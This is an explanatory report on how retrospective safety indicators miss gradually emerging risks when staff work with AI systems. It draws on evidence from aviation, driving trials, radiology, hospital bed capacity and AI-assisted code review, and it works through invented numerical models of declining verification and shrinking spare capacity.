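# Why Retrospective Safety Indicators Miss Gradually Emerging Risks in Human–AI Interaction

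## What safety indicators count, and what changes slowly when people work with AI

Safety indicators are the figures an organisation uses to judge how safe its work is. Airlines, hospitals, railways and power companies all use them, and most count things that have already gone wrong, such as crashes, injuries, equipment failures and problems reported by staff. People in these industries now work with AI systems that recommend a dose, a diagnosis or a new route for a delayed train, which creates risks that show up in these counts late or never. Staff gradually check the AI's recommendations less often, get busier, or lose some of the skill they would need to do the job without it. These changes are not accidents and few people would think to report them, but they can allow an error that staff would once have caught to reach a patient or passenger.

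### How an organisation knows whether it is safe

Managers can't observe safety directly, so they define it through events they can observe, and aviation has the most exact definitions. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that writes the common rules for air travel. ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024) defines an accident as an occurrence in the operation of an aircraft in which someone dies or suffers serious injury, the aircraft takes structural damage that would normally need major repair, or the aircraft goes missing. The thresholds have to be detailed so that countries can compare their counts. For example, a flight counts as an accident if a passenger breaks an arm in turbulence, but usually not if the passenger only breaks a finger.

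An incident is any occurrence, other than an accident, that affects or could affect safety. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong tablets and the patient is unharmed, the nurse has an incident to report. A near miss is an incident that almost caused harm. Aviation's nearest official term is "serious incident", and the first example in the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004) is a near collision that required an avoidance manoeuvre. According to ICAO, the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result". Near misses are therefore very valuable to investigators, who can learn the lessons of an accident without anyone having been hurt.

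Count any of these and the result is a retrospective indicator, also called a lagging indicator: a measure of harm or failure that has already occurred. A regulator might track runway excursions (aircraft running off the runway) per 1,000 landings. Dividing by the amount of activity matters. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) imagines three aircraft straying from their assigned height in July and six in August, which looks alarming until one learns that traffic doubled as well. The rate per flight has then not moved at all. (The manual has it falling, which is a slip.)

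A leading indicator is a measure meant to show that risk is rising before an accident happens. ICAO defines the term more narrowly, as a measure of the processes and inputs that keep an operation safe. Its example for runway excursions is the percentage of pilots trained in stabilised approaches, meaning descents flown at a steady speed and angle. Precursors, such as the number of unstabilised approaches per 1,000 landings, fall between leading and lagging indicators. They can warn of something worse, but ICAO's manual classes them as lagging because they are frequent, mild events that have already happened.

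ICAO acknowledges that accident counts are a weak measure of safety. Aviation has historically relied on them because accidents are prominent and easy to count. But a year may bring one accident or none, and an organisation that goes by that figure may feel safe when it is "perilously close to an accident". In its manual, ICAO advises using lagging and leading indicators together.

Much of the data behind lagging indicators comes from event-based reporting, in which an organisation learns only from discrete occurrences that somebody notices and reports. A train driver who passes a red signal, for example, knows that something happened and files a report, and the railway learns from it. ICAO requires states to run a mandatory reporting scheme for aviation and also recommends a voluntary one, because mandatory reports tend to cover hardware failures more than human performance. Voluntary reports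 can reveal bad procedures and other hidden conditions, but only if someone has recognised them as hazards. If, over eighteen months, a dispatcher gets out of the habit of opening a second screen to verify the computer's plan, no single event prompts a report.

### Trust, reliance and workload

Several things change when people use an AI system day after day, and writers on the subject often conflate them. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* (Jacomuzzi, Alioto and Magni, 2026) compares ten earlier reviews and finds "over-reliance" used for both a mechanism and its outcome. The paper classifies trust as a state of mind, reliance and verification as behaviours, and loss of skill as a long-run change in what a person can do.

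Trust is a person's attitude or expectation that the AI will perform well. Reliance is acting on the AI's output with little or no checking. Reliance is calibrated when it matches how dependable the AI is in the case at hand, so the right level can vary even with the same tool. Suppose a dosing tool is nearly always right for adults and often wrong for infants. A pharmacist who checks every tenth recommendation for all patients may be relying on the tool about the right amount for adults but far too much for infants. People can also rely too little. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, describe users who reject an accurate system after they see it fail once, and so lose its benefit.

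Workload, the demand a job makes on a person's time and attention, can cause people's reliance on an AI to differ from their trust in it. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) explains that railway control-centre staff watch traffic around the clock and respond to delays and defects by changing a train's speed, path or platform. In an emergency they may have only minutes to act. Railway operators are exploring AI assistants that would propose new schedules for staff to validate. A dispatcher might think such an assistant is mediocre but accept its plan as it stands because a signal has failed, trains are backing up and she has two minutes to decide. She would then be relying completely on an assistant she doesn't trust much. A colleague who admires the assistant may still work through every plan by hand when traffic is light,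 because the rules require it or because he likes to.

The evidence for this split is suggestive rather than strong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, found a few studies in which clinicians' confidence or self-reported trust did not change, and cautioned that their behavior may vary independently of such ratings. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical AI, offers a plausible mechanism. It describes over-reliance as greatest under time pressure and where the system has been accurate in the past, and says that unnecessary mental load makes it worse by using up the attention needed for critical evaluation. If so, staff on a busy ward could gradually come to rely heavily on a tool they don't especially like.

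A staff survey about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what staff do, and such records are scarce. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a 2026 systematic review, covered 11 studies of these systems in use. Only two planned in advance to monitor adverse events, and none reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it, which is one of the most basic measures of reliance.

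### Sudden failures and slow ones

A malfunction usually starts at an identifiable time. If a hospital's dosing tool starts recommending ten times the right dose on a Tuesday, somebody will probably notice by Wednesday. The hospital will switch the tool off and log the fault as a single incident, with a time and a description.

A gradually emerging risk grows through many small changes, none of which counts as an incident. For example, a nurse skips checking one AI recommendation because the last two hundred were fine. That decision may well be sensible, and so may the next one. After a year, the ward works differently, and no one can identify when the change happened.

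Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, list four features of the quiet failures that they think AI safety work neglects. These failures look like ordinary operations, they spread across people, software and institutions, they build up over time, and they weaken the mechanisms that would have caught them. The fourth feature is a problem for anyone who depends on reports, because the people who would raise the alarm are the ones whose alertness has changed. Kasneci and Kasneci also coin the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence would justify. Their article is a perspective piece, its curves are schematic, and it does not estimate how common the pattern is.

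*The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related view from engineering. Across 333 sources, it found that measurable safety improvements from AI often come with new harms that are scattered, hard to reproduce or slow to appear. The survey includes mineral extraction and the working conditions of data labellers, so it only loosely supports a claim about checking. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* provides more direct evidence that people miss slow change. Only 12.5% of its participants reported noticing that the AI they were using had become less reliable.

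Staff can reasonably check an AI system's outputs less often when the system is very dependable. If they examine nine outputs in ten from such a system, they are wasting time they could spend on patients, and if their reliance were calibrated, they would check fewer. Less checking becomes a problem when it falls further than the AI's dependability warrants. To a manager, the two cases look alike for a long time, because in both, work gets faster and no accidents occur.

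### An invented example

This small model uses only invented numbers to describe gradual change precisely. Each month, a hospital unit receives AI recommendations, some of which are wrong, and staff check a share of all the recommendations before acting.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | AI recommendations per month | 10,000 |
| e | share of recommendations that are wrong | 1% |
| v | checking rate: share of recommendations that staff examine independently | falls from 0.9 to 0.3 |
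| d | detection rate: share of wrong recommendations that staff recognise as wrong when they check | 90% |
| h | probability that an uncaught error causes harm | 0.0005 |

In any month N·e recommendations are wrong. Staff check a share v of those and recognise a share d of the ones they check, so the share of errors they stop is v·d, the catch rate. The remaining share, 1 − v·d, gets through, and each error that gets through does harm with probability h. Multiplying along the chain gives:

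Expected harms per month = N · e · (1 − v·d) · h

"Expected" means the average over many such months. Any actual month brings a whole number of harms, often zero.

Over 24 months, v falls in equal steps from 0.9 in the first month to 0.3 in the last, or about 2.6 percentage points a month. Nothing else changes, so the AI is as good at the end as it was at the start. A malfunction in this model would be a sudden jump in e, which stays constant throughout.

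The formula follows the usual logic of two safeguards in a row. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026), which argues for testing AI together with the people who use it, states that a shared workflow fails only when the person and the AI both miss the same hazard. It calculates that if a person finds 80% of hazards and an AI finds 70%, 6% of hazards will get past both (20% × 30%). This multiplication holds only if the hazards the AI misses are no harder than average for the person to find, and often they will be harder. The invented unit avoids this problem because d refers only to outputs that are wrong, however convincing they look.

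The model makes the simplifying assumption that staff check wrong recommendations no more often than right ones. An experienced nurse may be good at spotting an odd-looking dose, in which case the unit would catch more errors than the formula implies. The model also keeps d at 90%, which is optimistic because people who seldom check may get worse at checking. Finally, it treats every caught error as harmless, though catching one can take time that a patient needed.

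### From a change in behaviour to a statistic

If the unit's managers rely on monthly safety figures to detect change, they face a problem like one that occupational health researchers have studied. *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance* (Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman, 2002) adapts a "filter model" from earlier Australian research to trace how a workplace injury enters the official US figures. The worker has to perceive the injury, connect it with the job, think it worth reporting and tell a supervisor. The supervisor has to accept that it is genuine and work-related, and record it. Then the national survey has to sample that employer's log. Each step filters out some cases, and those that remain are fewer and more severe. According to the paper, the main US sources have understated work-related injury and illness by as much as several hundred percent.

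Their chain starts with an event. A decline in checking is a step further back, because at first there is no event at all. For a warning about it to show up in a count of harms, the following has to happen in order:

1. Behaviour changes. Staff check fewer of the AI's recommendations, or check them with less care.
2. An error gets through. The AI has to be wrong in a case that nobody examines, or that somebody examines and passes.
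3. Harm follows. In the invented unit, 1,999 uncaught errors in 2,000 do no damage. (A near-miss report can bypass this stage, but only if someone spots the error anyway.)
4. Someone notices, and connects the harm with the AI's mistake and the missing check. In a hospital the patient's illness is always a rival explanation.
5. Someone reports it, in a form that the organisation's system accepts.
6. The organisation reads the trend. A person has to put the reports from many months side by side and recognise a rising rate in what could also be a run of bad luck.

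## How trust grows and checking declines while results stay good

In the invented hospital unit, staff go from checking 90% of the AI's recommendations to checking 30% over two years. Learning from experience is enough to cause this decline, even if no one is lazy, because the AI is usually right.

### How the loop works

Suppose a nurse in the unit's first month receives AI recommendations of which one in a hundred is wrong, and she recognises nine in ten of the wrong ones she examines. On average, she has to examine about 111 recommendations to catch one error. If a check takes two minutes, she spends nearly four hours checking for each error she catches. After the other 110 checks, she does what the AI recommended, which she could have done without checking.

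One busy afternoon she skips a few checks. Each had a 0.9% chance of catching an error, and an uncaught error in this unit does harm one time in 2,000, so each skip adds about one chance in 220,000 of hurting someone. Almost certainly nothing happens. On the next busy afternoon she feels more comfortable skipping checks and skips more, and again nothing happens. She now has more time for patients and a longer run of good results. Nothing in her working day gives her a reason to go back to checking everything.

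Those good results are also weaker evidence than they used to be. When she skips a check and the AI is wrong, she usually doesn't find out and remembers the case as another success, so the AI looks better the less she checks. Across the unit, staff catch 81 errors in the first month and 27 in the last, although the AI makes 100 mistakes in both. A manager who tracked only corrections would conclude that the AI was making a third as many mistakes. Dividing the errors caught by the number of checks would give 0.9% in both months and show that the AI hadn't improved, but only if someone had recorded the checks.

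When a clinician skips a check, there is no event to report on a form. If the recommendation was right, the patient does as well as if the clinician had checked it. If it was wrong but did no harm, the ward still sees an ordinary result. The ward sees a problem only when a wrong recommendation hurts someone, and by then the clinician may have been skipping checks for a year.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates the feedback loop between trust and checking. On every task, each simulated user solves the problem alone, accepts the AI's answer unchecked, or verifies the answer. The outcome changes the user's belief about the AI, which shapes the next choice. In this model, collective overreliance is a shift across the population from verifying answers to accepting them unchecked. A simulation can show that the loop is internally consistent, but we need other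 evidence to show that people behave this way.

In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, participants saw less value in continuing to check after repeated success. They also weighed the stakes, the time they had and their interest in the task. Several said they had chosen to check less, but others realised only afterwards that they had done so. One participant said that an AI's citation of a non-existent article "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to verify things. Noticing an error therefore lowers trust and prompts more checking. Users of a very good tool get few such reminders, so they may be less alert than users of an unreliable one.

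### Complacency in the laboratory

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation can make people worse at catching its failures. Forty people steered and managed fuel by hand in a computer flight simulation over four 30-minute sessions, while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the variable one.

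The experiment compared automation that performed steadily with automation whose performance varied, and some of the steady routines were consistently poor. The results therefore support a slightly modified version of the usual loop. People stop watching a system once it has become predictable, and a system can be predictable without being highly accurate.

Parasuraman and colleagues also found that when people only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. The lapse appeared only when other work competed for their attention. People seem to have shifted their attention to the tasks that appeared to need it, as a nurse with six patients does, rather than become drowsy. A hospital AI with steady accuracy, used alongside other work, resembles the condition in which people did worst.

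Two hours in a simulator can't show what happens over weeks, though. For that, the best evidence comes from cars.

### Drivers over a month

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab lent 29 Boston-area drivers a Volvo S90 for four weeks each. The car's partial automation system, Pilot Assist, steers within the lane and keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver remains responsible and must keep watching the road. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) used video to measure how much of the time drivers were doing something else with their hands and eyes, such as using a phone, eating or grooming. They split the drivers into three groups because Volvo's dealers updated the software twice during the study.

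| Group | Distracted, driving manually: weeks 1–2, then 3–4 | Distracted, using Pilot Assist: weeks 1–2, then 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist in weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1%, then 16.8% | 5.7%, then 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8%, then 9.6% | 7.4%, then 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2%, then 18.7% | 31.8%, then 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B largely followed the loop. At first they were less distracted with the automation on than when driving by hand, as if they didn't yet trust it. By the second fortnight, their distraction with Pilot Assist had more than tripled.

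The last column is a reason for caution, because group B's 24.7% comes from a total of about 36 minutes of driving by ten people. In the statistical model, group A's odds of distraction with Pilot Assist rose by a factor of 3.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.96 to 11.2, so the data are barely compatible with no change. Group B's odds rose by a factor of 4.4, with an interval from 1.2 to 15.8. Group A also doesn't independently confirm the IIHS team's earlier result, because its drivers are the same ten people whom Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) studied in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*.

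Group C shows no growth in distraction because its drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start. They did far more highway driving, and their training emphasised the system's benefits, while the other groups heard more about its limits. Their trust may have grown and their checking declined within the first few days, or they may never have been wary. Either way, anyone looking for a rising trend from week one onward would have missed the worst group.

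A second IIHS trial, reported in *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), tracked the warnings given to 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month and had never used partial automation before. When Autopilot sensed no hands on the wheel, it displayed a reminder. If the driver didn't respond, the alerts escalated, and eventually the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

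IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26% from the first week to the fourth, while escalations fell by 64%. Video showed drivers looking away, taking both hands off the wheel and doing other things more often in the seconds around each alert. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before an alert, and that nudging the wheel let them ignore it for longer. A count of only the more serious alerts would have made the drivers appear more attentive.

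This is the clearest case in the driving research of an event count improving while the behaviour behind it got worse, but it is a small one. The drivers let only 72 alerts escalate, and one driver caused 12 of the 16 lockouts. The researchers coded behaviour only around alerts, so the figures don't cover attention over whole journeys. The trials also don't show that the drivers became more likely to crash, and IIHS calls the safety impact hard to measure. In a separate study of BMW and Nissan vehicles, IIHS found that partial automation added no safety benefit beyond crash avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking.

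### Advice from AI systems

Research on AI advice is newer and mostly covers shorter periods. In the user study for *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), people worked with language models to plan and carry out multi-step tasks. Early in a session, they often checked intermediate results, sometimes by redoing calculations by hand. In the second half, they rushed to finish and accepted plausible-looking outputs. Their trust rose with experience, and they still rated themselves as having strong verification habits, which suggests that questionnaires are a poor way to measure checking. But tiredness also grows during a session, and the study attributes the decline partly to fatigue. A night's sleep would relieve the fatigue but leave the trust, so the two have different implications for how much people on a ward would check after a year.

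*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports three surveys conducted over about six months in one academic institute. It suggests that AI moved the slow part of people's work from producing answers to verifying them. If so, a person in a hurry can now save the most time by verifying less.

Surveys find that people often don't check AI output. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it. Because this figure covers a single point in time, it can't show whether those employees used to check more. It also doesn't distinguish low-stakes output, such as a drafted email, from high-stakes output, such as a drug dose.

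The loop may not apply everywhere. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that in most of the classic research, people accept or reject a single recommendation, often with no practical way to verify it on the spot. A chatbot user can easily rephrase the question, look up a fact or ask for the reasoning. The paper raises the possibility that checking might then become a routine that people follow however much they trust the system. This seems reasonable where checking is easy, but it is less reassuring in cases such as a dispatcher having two minutes to reroute a train.

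### Why people who still check miss more

So far only the checking rate, v, has changed, while the detection rate, d, has stayed at 90%. There is good evidence that d also falls when errors become rare, for reasons mostly unrelated to trust.

People searching for something miss a larger share of it when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes the original laboratory result. People missed 7% of targets when a target appeared in 50% of the displays, 16% when one appeared in 10%, and 30% when one appeared in 1%. Each target became harder to find as targets became rarer, even though the targets themselves hadn't changed.

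The leading explanation for the misses is that people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner and want more evidence before they will say that something is there. Eye-tracking shows that they make fewer eye movements and more often fail to look at the target at all. Kunar reports that a large effect remains after experimenters remove the misses caused by pressing the "nothing here" key out of habit, which some researchers have argued account for most of the misses.

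Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of a hospital's breast-screening service. They spread these over nine months, so that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. In that session, all six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed in ordinary work.

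The two settings differed in more than prevalence, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge, because the laboratory readers knew they were in a study. People would presumably try harder with what they believed were real patients, which would push the result the other way. A bigger limitation here is that finding a tumour in an image is a different task from checking a recommended dose. A pharmacist can look the dose up, and a lookup doesn't get harder because the last 500 doses were fine. But a lot of checking consists of glancing at something and judging whether it looks right, and the effect probably matters most there.

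In the invented unit, if d fell from 90% to 70% while v stayed at 0.9, the errors that get through would rise from 19 a month to 37. Staff would still examine as many recommendations as before, and a log of their checks would look perfect. The experiments stop at a prevalence of about 1%, so they don't show how much further d would fall if the AI's error rate dropped to 0.2%, but there's no obvious reason for the decline to stop at 1%.

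### Multiplying the miss rates

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* multiplies the miss rates of a person and an AI to get the share of hazards that both miss. If the person misses 20% and the AI misses 40%, only 8% of hazards get past both (20% × 40%), so even a mediocre AI looks very useful.

The general rule for two safeguards is:

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(person misses, given that the AI missed)

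The 8% figure assumes that the person misses 20% of the hazards the AI misses. This is correct if their misses are independent, meaning that the person is as likely to spot a hazard when the AI has missed it as at any other time. Reliance breaks this independence. If the person looks independently at a share v of cases and otherwise assumes that all is well when the AI raises no warning, their chance of missing a hazard that the AI missed is 1 − 0.8v. Together they miss 8% of hazards when v is 1, 24% when v is 0.5, and about 30% when v is 0.3.

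Working alone, the person missed 20% of cases. The pair miss more than that once v drops below 0.625. With these figures, someone who still examines three in five cases with full care has lost all the benefit of the AI, while a manager who assumes independence still expects the pair to miss only 8%.

Experiments suggest that the second term can change a lot. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment on AI suggestions in which inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings of medical scans fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the suggestion was wrong. If a reader went wrong in 80% of the cases where the AI did, the 8% would become 32%. This applies a figure from one task to another, and experienced readers may well resist wrong suggestions better, but it suggests how far off the simple product could be.

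*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a milder result for 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on questions it had answered incorrectly. The assistance therefore helped people mainly where the AI needed no correction. This asymmetry did not appear when people instead answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the AI's answers.

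Bad advice may also stop people from admitting that they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that participants who received AI advice became less willing to say they didn't know, even though they had an incentive to be accurate. The AI was almost always wrong on the questions used, so the result may not carry over to a system that is usually right.

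*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* concedes that errors become most dangerous when people defer uncritically to a wrong AI. It argues that human and AI errors stay largely separate when the AI acts as an advisory or audit layer, since software doesn't get tired. Software doesn't, but whether the errors stay separate depends on what the person does, and each round of growing trust and declining checking makes separation less likely.

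Having people search an image before they see the computer's markings helps somewhat. Kunar trained students to search mammograms and compared showing them the markings at once with showing them only after the students had searched for themselves. The students missed fewer cancers overall when they searched first, and raised no more false alarms. But Kunar also describes eye-tracking research in which people who knew that computer help was coming relied on it in advance, covering less of the image on their first look.

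### When less checking is the right decision

Kasneci and Kasneci's term "calibration debt" is useful for describing the result of this loop. In their conceptual account, each satisfactory use increases reliance, and severe failures are too rare to bring it back into line with the evidence, so the gap may first become visible when it causes real damage. To measure this debt, a hospital would need to know how much its staff check and how much they should check, which is harder to determine.

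Perhaps staff ought to check much less. Suppose the AI in the invented unit improves until only 0.2% of its recommendations are wrong, and staff respond by cutting v from 0.9 to 0.3. At two minutes a check, they save 200 hours a month, which they can spend on patients. The number of errors that get through still falls, from about 19 a month to 15. Returning to the old level of checking would stop roughly 11 more errors a month but take up those 200 hours, so it would be hard to call the staff complacent for checking less.

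*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives this objection a mathematical form, and a short calculation conveys the idea. Say that a minute of checking costs c, an error that escapes costs L, and the chance that an error survives t minutes of checking is exp(−kt), where k measures how quickly checking finds things. With a share e of outputs wrong, the expected cost per output is:

c·t + e·L·exp(−kt)

Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives the cheapest amount of checking, at which:

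e·exp(−kt) = c / (kL)

The left-hand side is the rate at which errors escape, and the right-hand side doesn't contain e. A sensible worker therefore lets through the same number of errors however good the AI gets, and the only gain is time saved on checking. The exception is when e falls below c/(kL). The sensible amount of checking is then zero, and a better AI does mean fewer escapes. *Counting the Bandages* makes the same prediction for well-calibrated workers. This prediction depends on the exponential curve, and under other assumptions about how checking finds errors, the escape rate changes as the AI improves. The paper tested some of its other predictions on AI reviewers, so evidence that human staff behave this way is still missing.

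The objection holds as far as present harm goes.

 

What it leaves out is exposure, meaning how much worse things would get if the AI changed. The two come apart in the unit's own figures:

| Situation | Share wrong (e) | Checking rate (v) | Wrong per month | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 0.9 | 100 | 19 |
| AI improves, checking stays the same | 0.2% | 0.9 | 20 | 4 |
| AI improves, checking falls | 0.2% | 0.3 | 20 | 15 |
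| AI gets worse again, checking stays low | 1% | 0.3 | 100 | 73 |

Between the first row and the third, present harm falls by about a quarter, while exposure almost quadruples, from 19 to 73 of every 100 wrong recommendations getting through. The extra exposure does not raise harm above its starting level while the AI stays good. But if a software update goes wrong, or the hospital starts treating a group of patients that the system handles badly, and e returns to 1%, then 73 errors a month reach patients. On the first day, when the AI was exactly as good, 19 did.

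With v at 0.3, the unit is better off than at the start only while e stays below about 0.26%. So the case for checking less depends on staff noticing when the AI gets worse and checking more again. Their catches would jump from about 5 a month to 27, but that is still less than one per nurse in a unit of 40, and few participants in the diagnostics experiment reported noticing a similar decline. Someone who added up the whole unit's catches every month would see the jump straight away.

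## How rising workload and fading skill stay hidden until spare capacity runs out

If the AI gets worse, staff can go back to checking its answers only if they have the time and can still recognise a wrong one. This takes spare capacity, which is the time, attention and skill people have left to handle something unexpected. It can shrink for months while a unit treats as many patients as ever, because people compensate.

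### Compensation and decompensation

A nurse with more work than fits in her shift moves faster, leaves the paperwork for tomorrow and skips the checks that seem least important. She still gets her patients their medicine on time by using up spare capacity that nobody measures, so her manager sees a normal shift.

The safety researcher David Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, uses the term decompensation for when a system exhausts its capacity to respond while disturbances keep coming. The term comes from medicine, where a patient who is bleeding internally can keep a near-normal blood pressure for a while because the heart beats faster and the blood vessels narrow. When these responses reach their limit, the pressure drops quickly. Similarly, as ice builds up on one wing of an aircraft, an autopilot can keep the aircraft level by steering harder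 and harder against the roll. The pilots see a level aircraft until the autopilot can't steer any harder, and then they have to take over an aircraft that is already rolling.

Blood pressure can be a poor early warning because the body works to keep it steady. Doctors also watch the pulse, which shows how hard the body is working, but few organisations have a comparable measure. Woods argues that organisations easily overlook the resources that let people extend what they can do when surprised, and unintentionally reduce those resources when responding to pressure for more output.

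The invented hospital unit can illustrate this with a few more assumptions. Say that its staff have 400 hours a month for work connected with the AI. Checking all 10,000 recommendations at two minutes each would take 333 hours. Everything else in that budget, such as sorting out cases the AI can't handle, takes 100 hours in the first month, and staff check recommendations in whatever time is left:

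v = (400 − hours of other work) / 333

This gives a checking rate of 0.9 in the first month. If the other work then grows by 8.7 hours a month, v falls to 0.3 by month 24, as in the original example, even though nobody trusts the AI more than before. The unit finishes all its other work on time throughout, and could continue to do so for another eleven months before it ran out of checking time to cut.

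A bad winter might add 150 hours of work in a single month. In month 1, this would lower v to 0.45 and let about 60 errors through instead of 19, but staff would still finish all their other work. In month 24, 50 hours of patient care would go undone even if staff dropped every check. A manager who tracked only completed work would have had no reason to expect this difference. The model assumes that staff always drop checks first. In practice, they might also skip breaks or stay late, which would hide the problem for longer.

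### "Going solid"

In *Going solid*, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) describe how a whole hospital can run out of spare capacity. The title is nuclear power slang for a steam boiler filling completely with water. A boiler is manageable as long as it contains both steam and water, because steam compresses easily and cushions changes in pressure. Water hardly compresses, so when the boiler goes solid, its behaviour changes suddenly and it becomes dangerous and hard to control.

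In a hospital, empty beds are spare capacity. Cook and Rasmussen describe a large US hospital whose beds had been full for several weeks. Near the end of an operation on patient A, a nurse called the recovery room and learned that it had no space. One of its places held patient B, who should have gone straight to intensive care. Patient C was in the intensive care bed but was well enough to move to an ordinary ward. The ward bed held patient D, who was ready to go home and was waiting for a relative to collect him. The delay in collecting patient D therefore held up the operating theatre. A few empty beds at any of these stages would have prevented this.

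The hospital stayed in this state for about five weeks. Nurses and administrators kept it running by matching each expected discharge with the expected end of an operation, and senior managers were soon making decisions about individual beds. In another case, it had become routine to start surgery before a bed was available. One team cancelled an operation after anaesthetising the patient because the intensive care bed they were counting on did not become free.

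According to Cook and Rasmussen, going solid makes accidents more likely, harder to foresee and harder to recover from, though it doesn't directly cause them. It can also improve a hospital's finances by spreading fixed costs over more patients, so the accounts may look best when the hospital has no slack left.

A standard queueing formula helps explain why the trouble comes on so quickly. If patients arrive at random at a single scanner and their scans vary randomly in length, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average scan length, where u is the fraction of time the scanner is busy. The average wait is four scan lengths when the scanner is busy 80% of the time, nine at 90%, and nineteen at 95%. A hospital is much more complicated than one scanner, but its waits also tend to grow slowly at first and then very fast as it gets busier.

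Cook and Rasmussen also cite the "law of stretched systems", which holds that every system operates at its capacity because people use any improvement to stretch the system further. If this applies to AI, the time AI saves will soon go into extra work.

### What AI does to workload

When an AI system takes over much of the routine part of a job, the people who use it are left to review its output and handle the cases it can't, and their employer may start to expect more from them. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) describes how expectations rise for engineers who analyse the hazards of new machines. Managers see an AI draft a preliminary analysis in minutes, so they allow less time for the whole job, and the engineers have less time to think about hazards the AI left out. This argument is theoretical, but there is now some evidence from real workplaces.

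The longest record comes from a software company with several hundred engineers. Its developers submit each proposed change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague usually reviews before the change goes in. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025.

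The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without commenting. Automated review rose from 19% to 84% of pull requests.

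None of this was visible in the figure the company had chosen as its target. Most pull requests were still merged, and the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. Perhaps the missing reviews had never caught much, or the automated reviewers caught the same things. Defects may also take longer to surface than the study lasted. The study's measures miss many defects and any code that is merely hard to maintain, so He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

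The thinner reviews seem better explained by the volume of changes and the company's decision to send more of them to automated review than by special trust in AI-written code. Among changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review, and they received about 9% more human comments. The company was also unusual in having unlimited AI budgets and a public target.

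A smaller study found that employees can take on more work without being set a target. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a 200-person US technology company for eight months. Ye observed people at work and conducted more than 40 interviews. She told Counts, a writer at the university's business school, that employees took on tasks others would once have done, sent prompts during lunch and in the evening, and kept several pieces of AI work going at once. They often found this exciting at the time, but on reflection some felt busier and more stretched. The extra effort gradually became expected. In *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports finding the productivity boost from AI exhausting in his own work. The Berkeley research covers one company and doesn't show whether employees made more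 mistakes.

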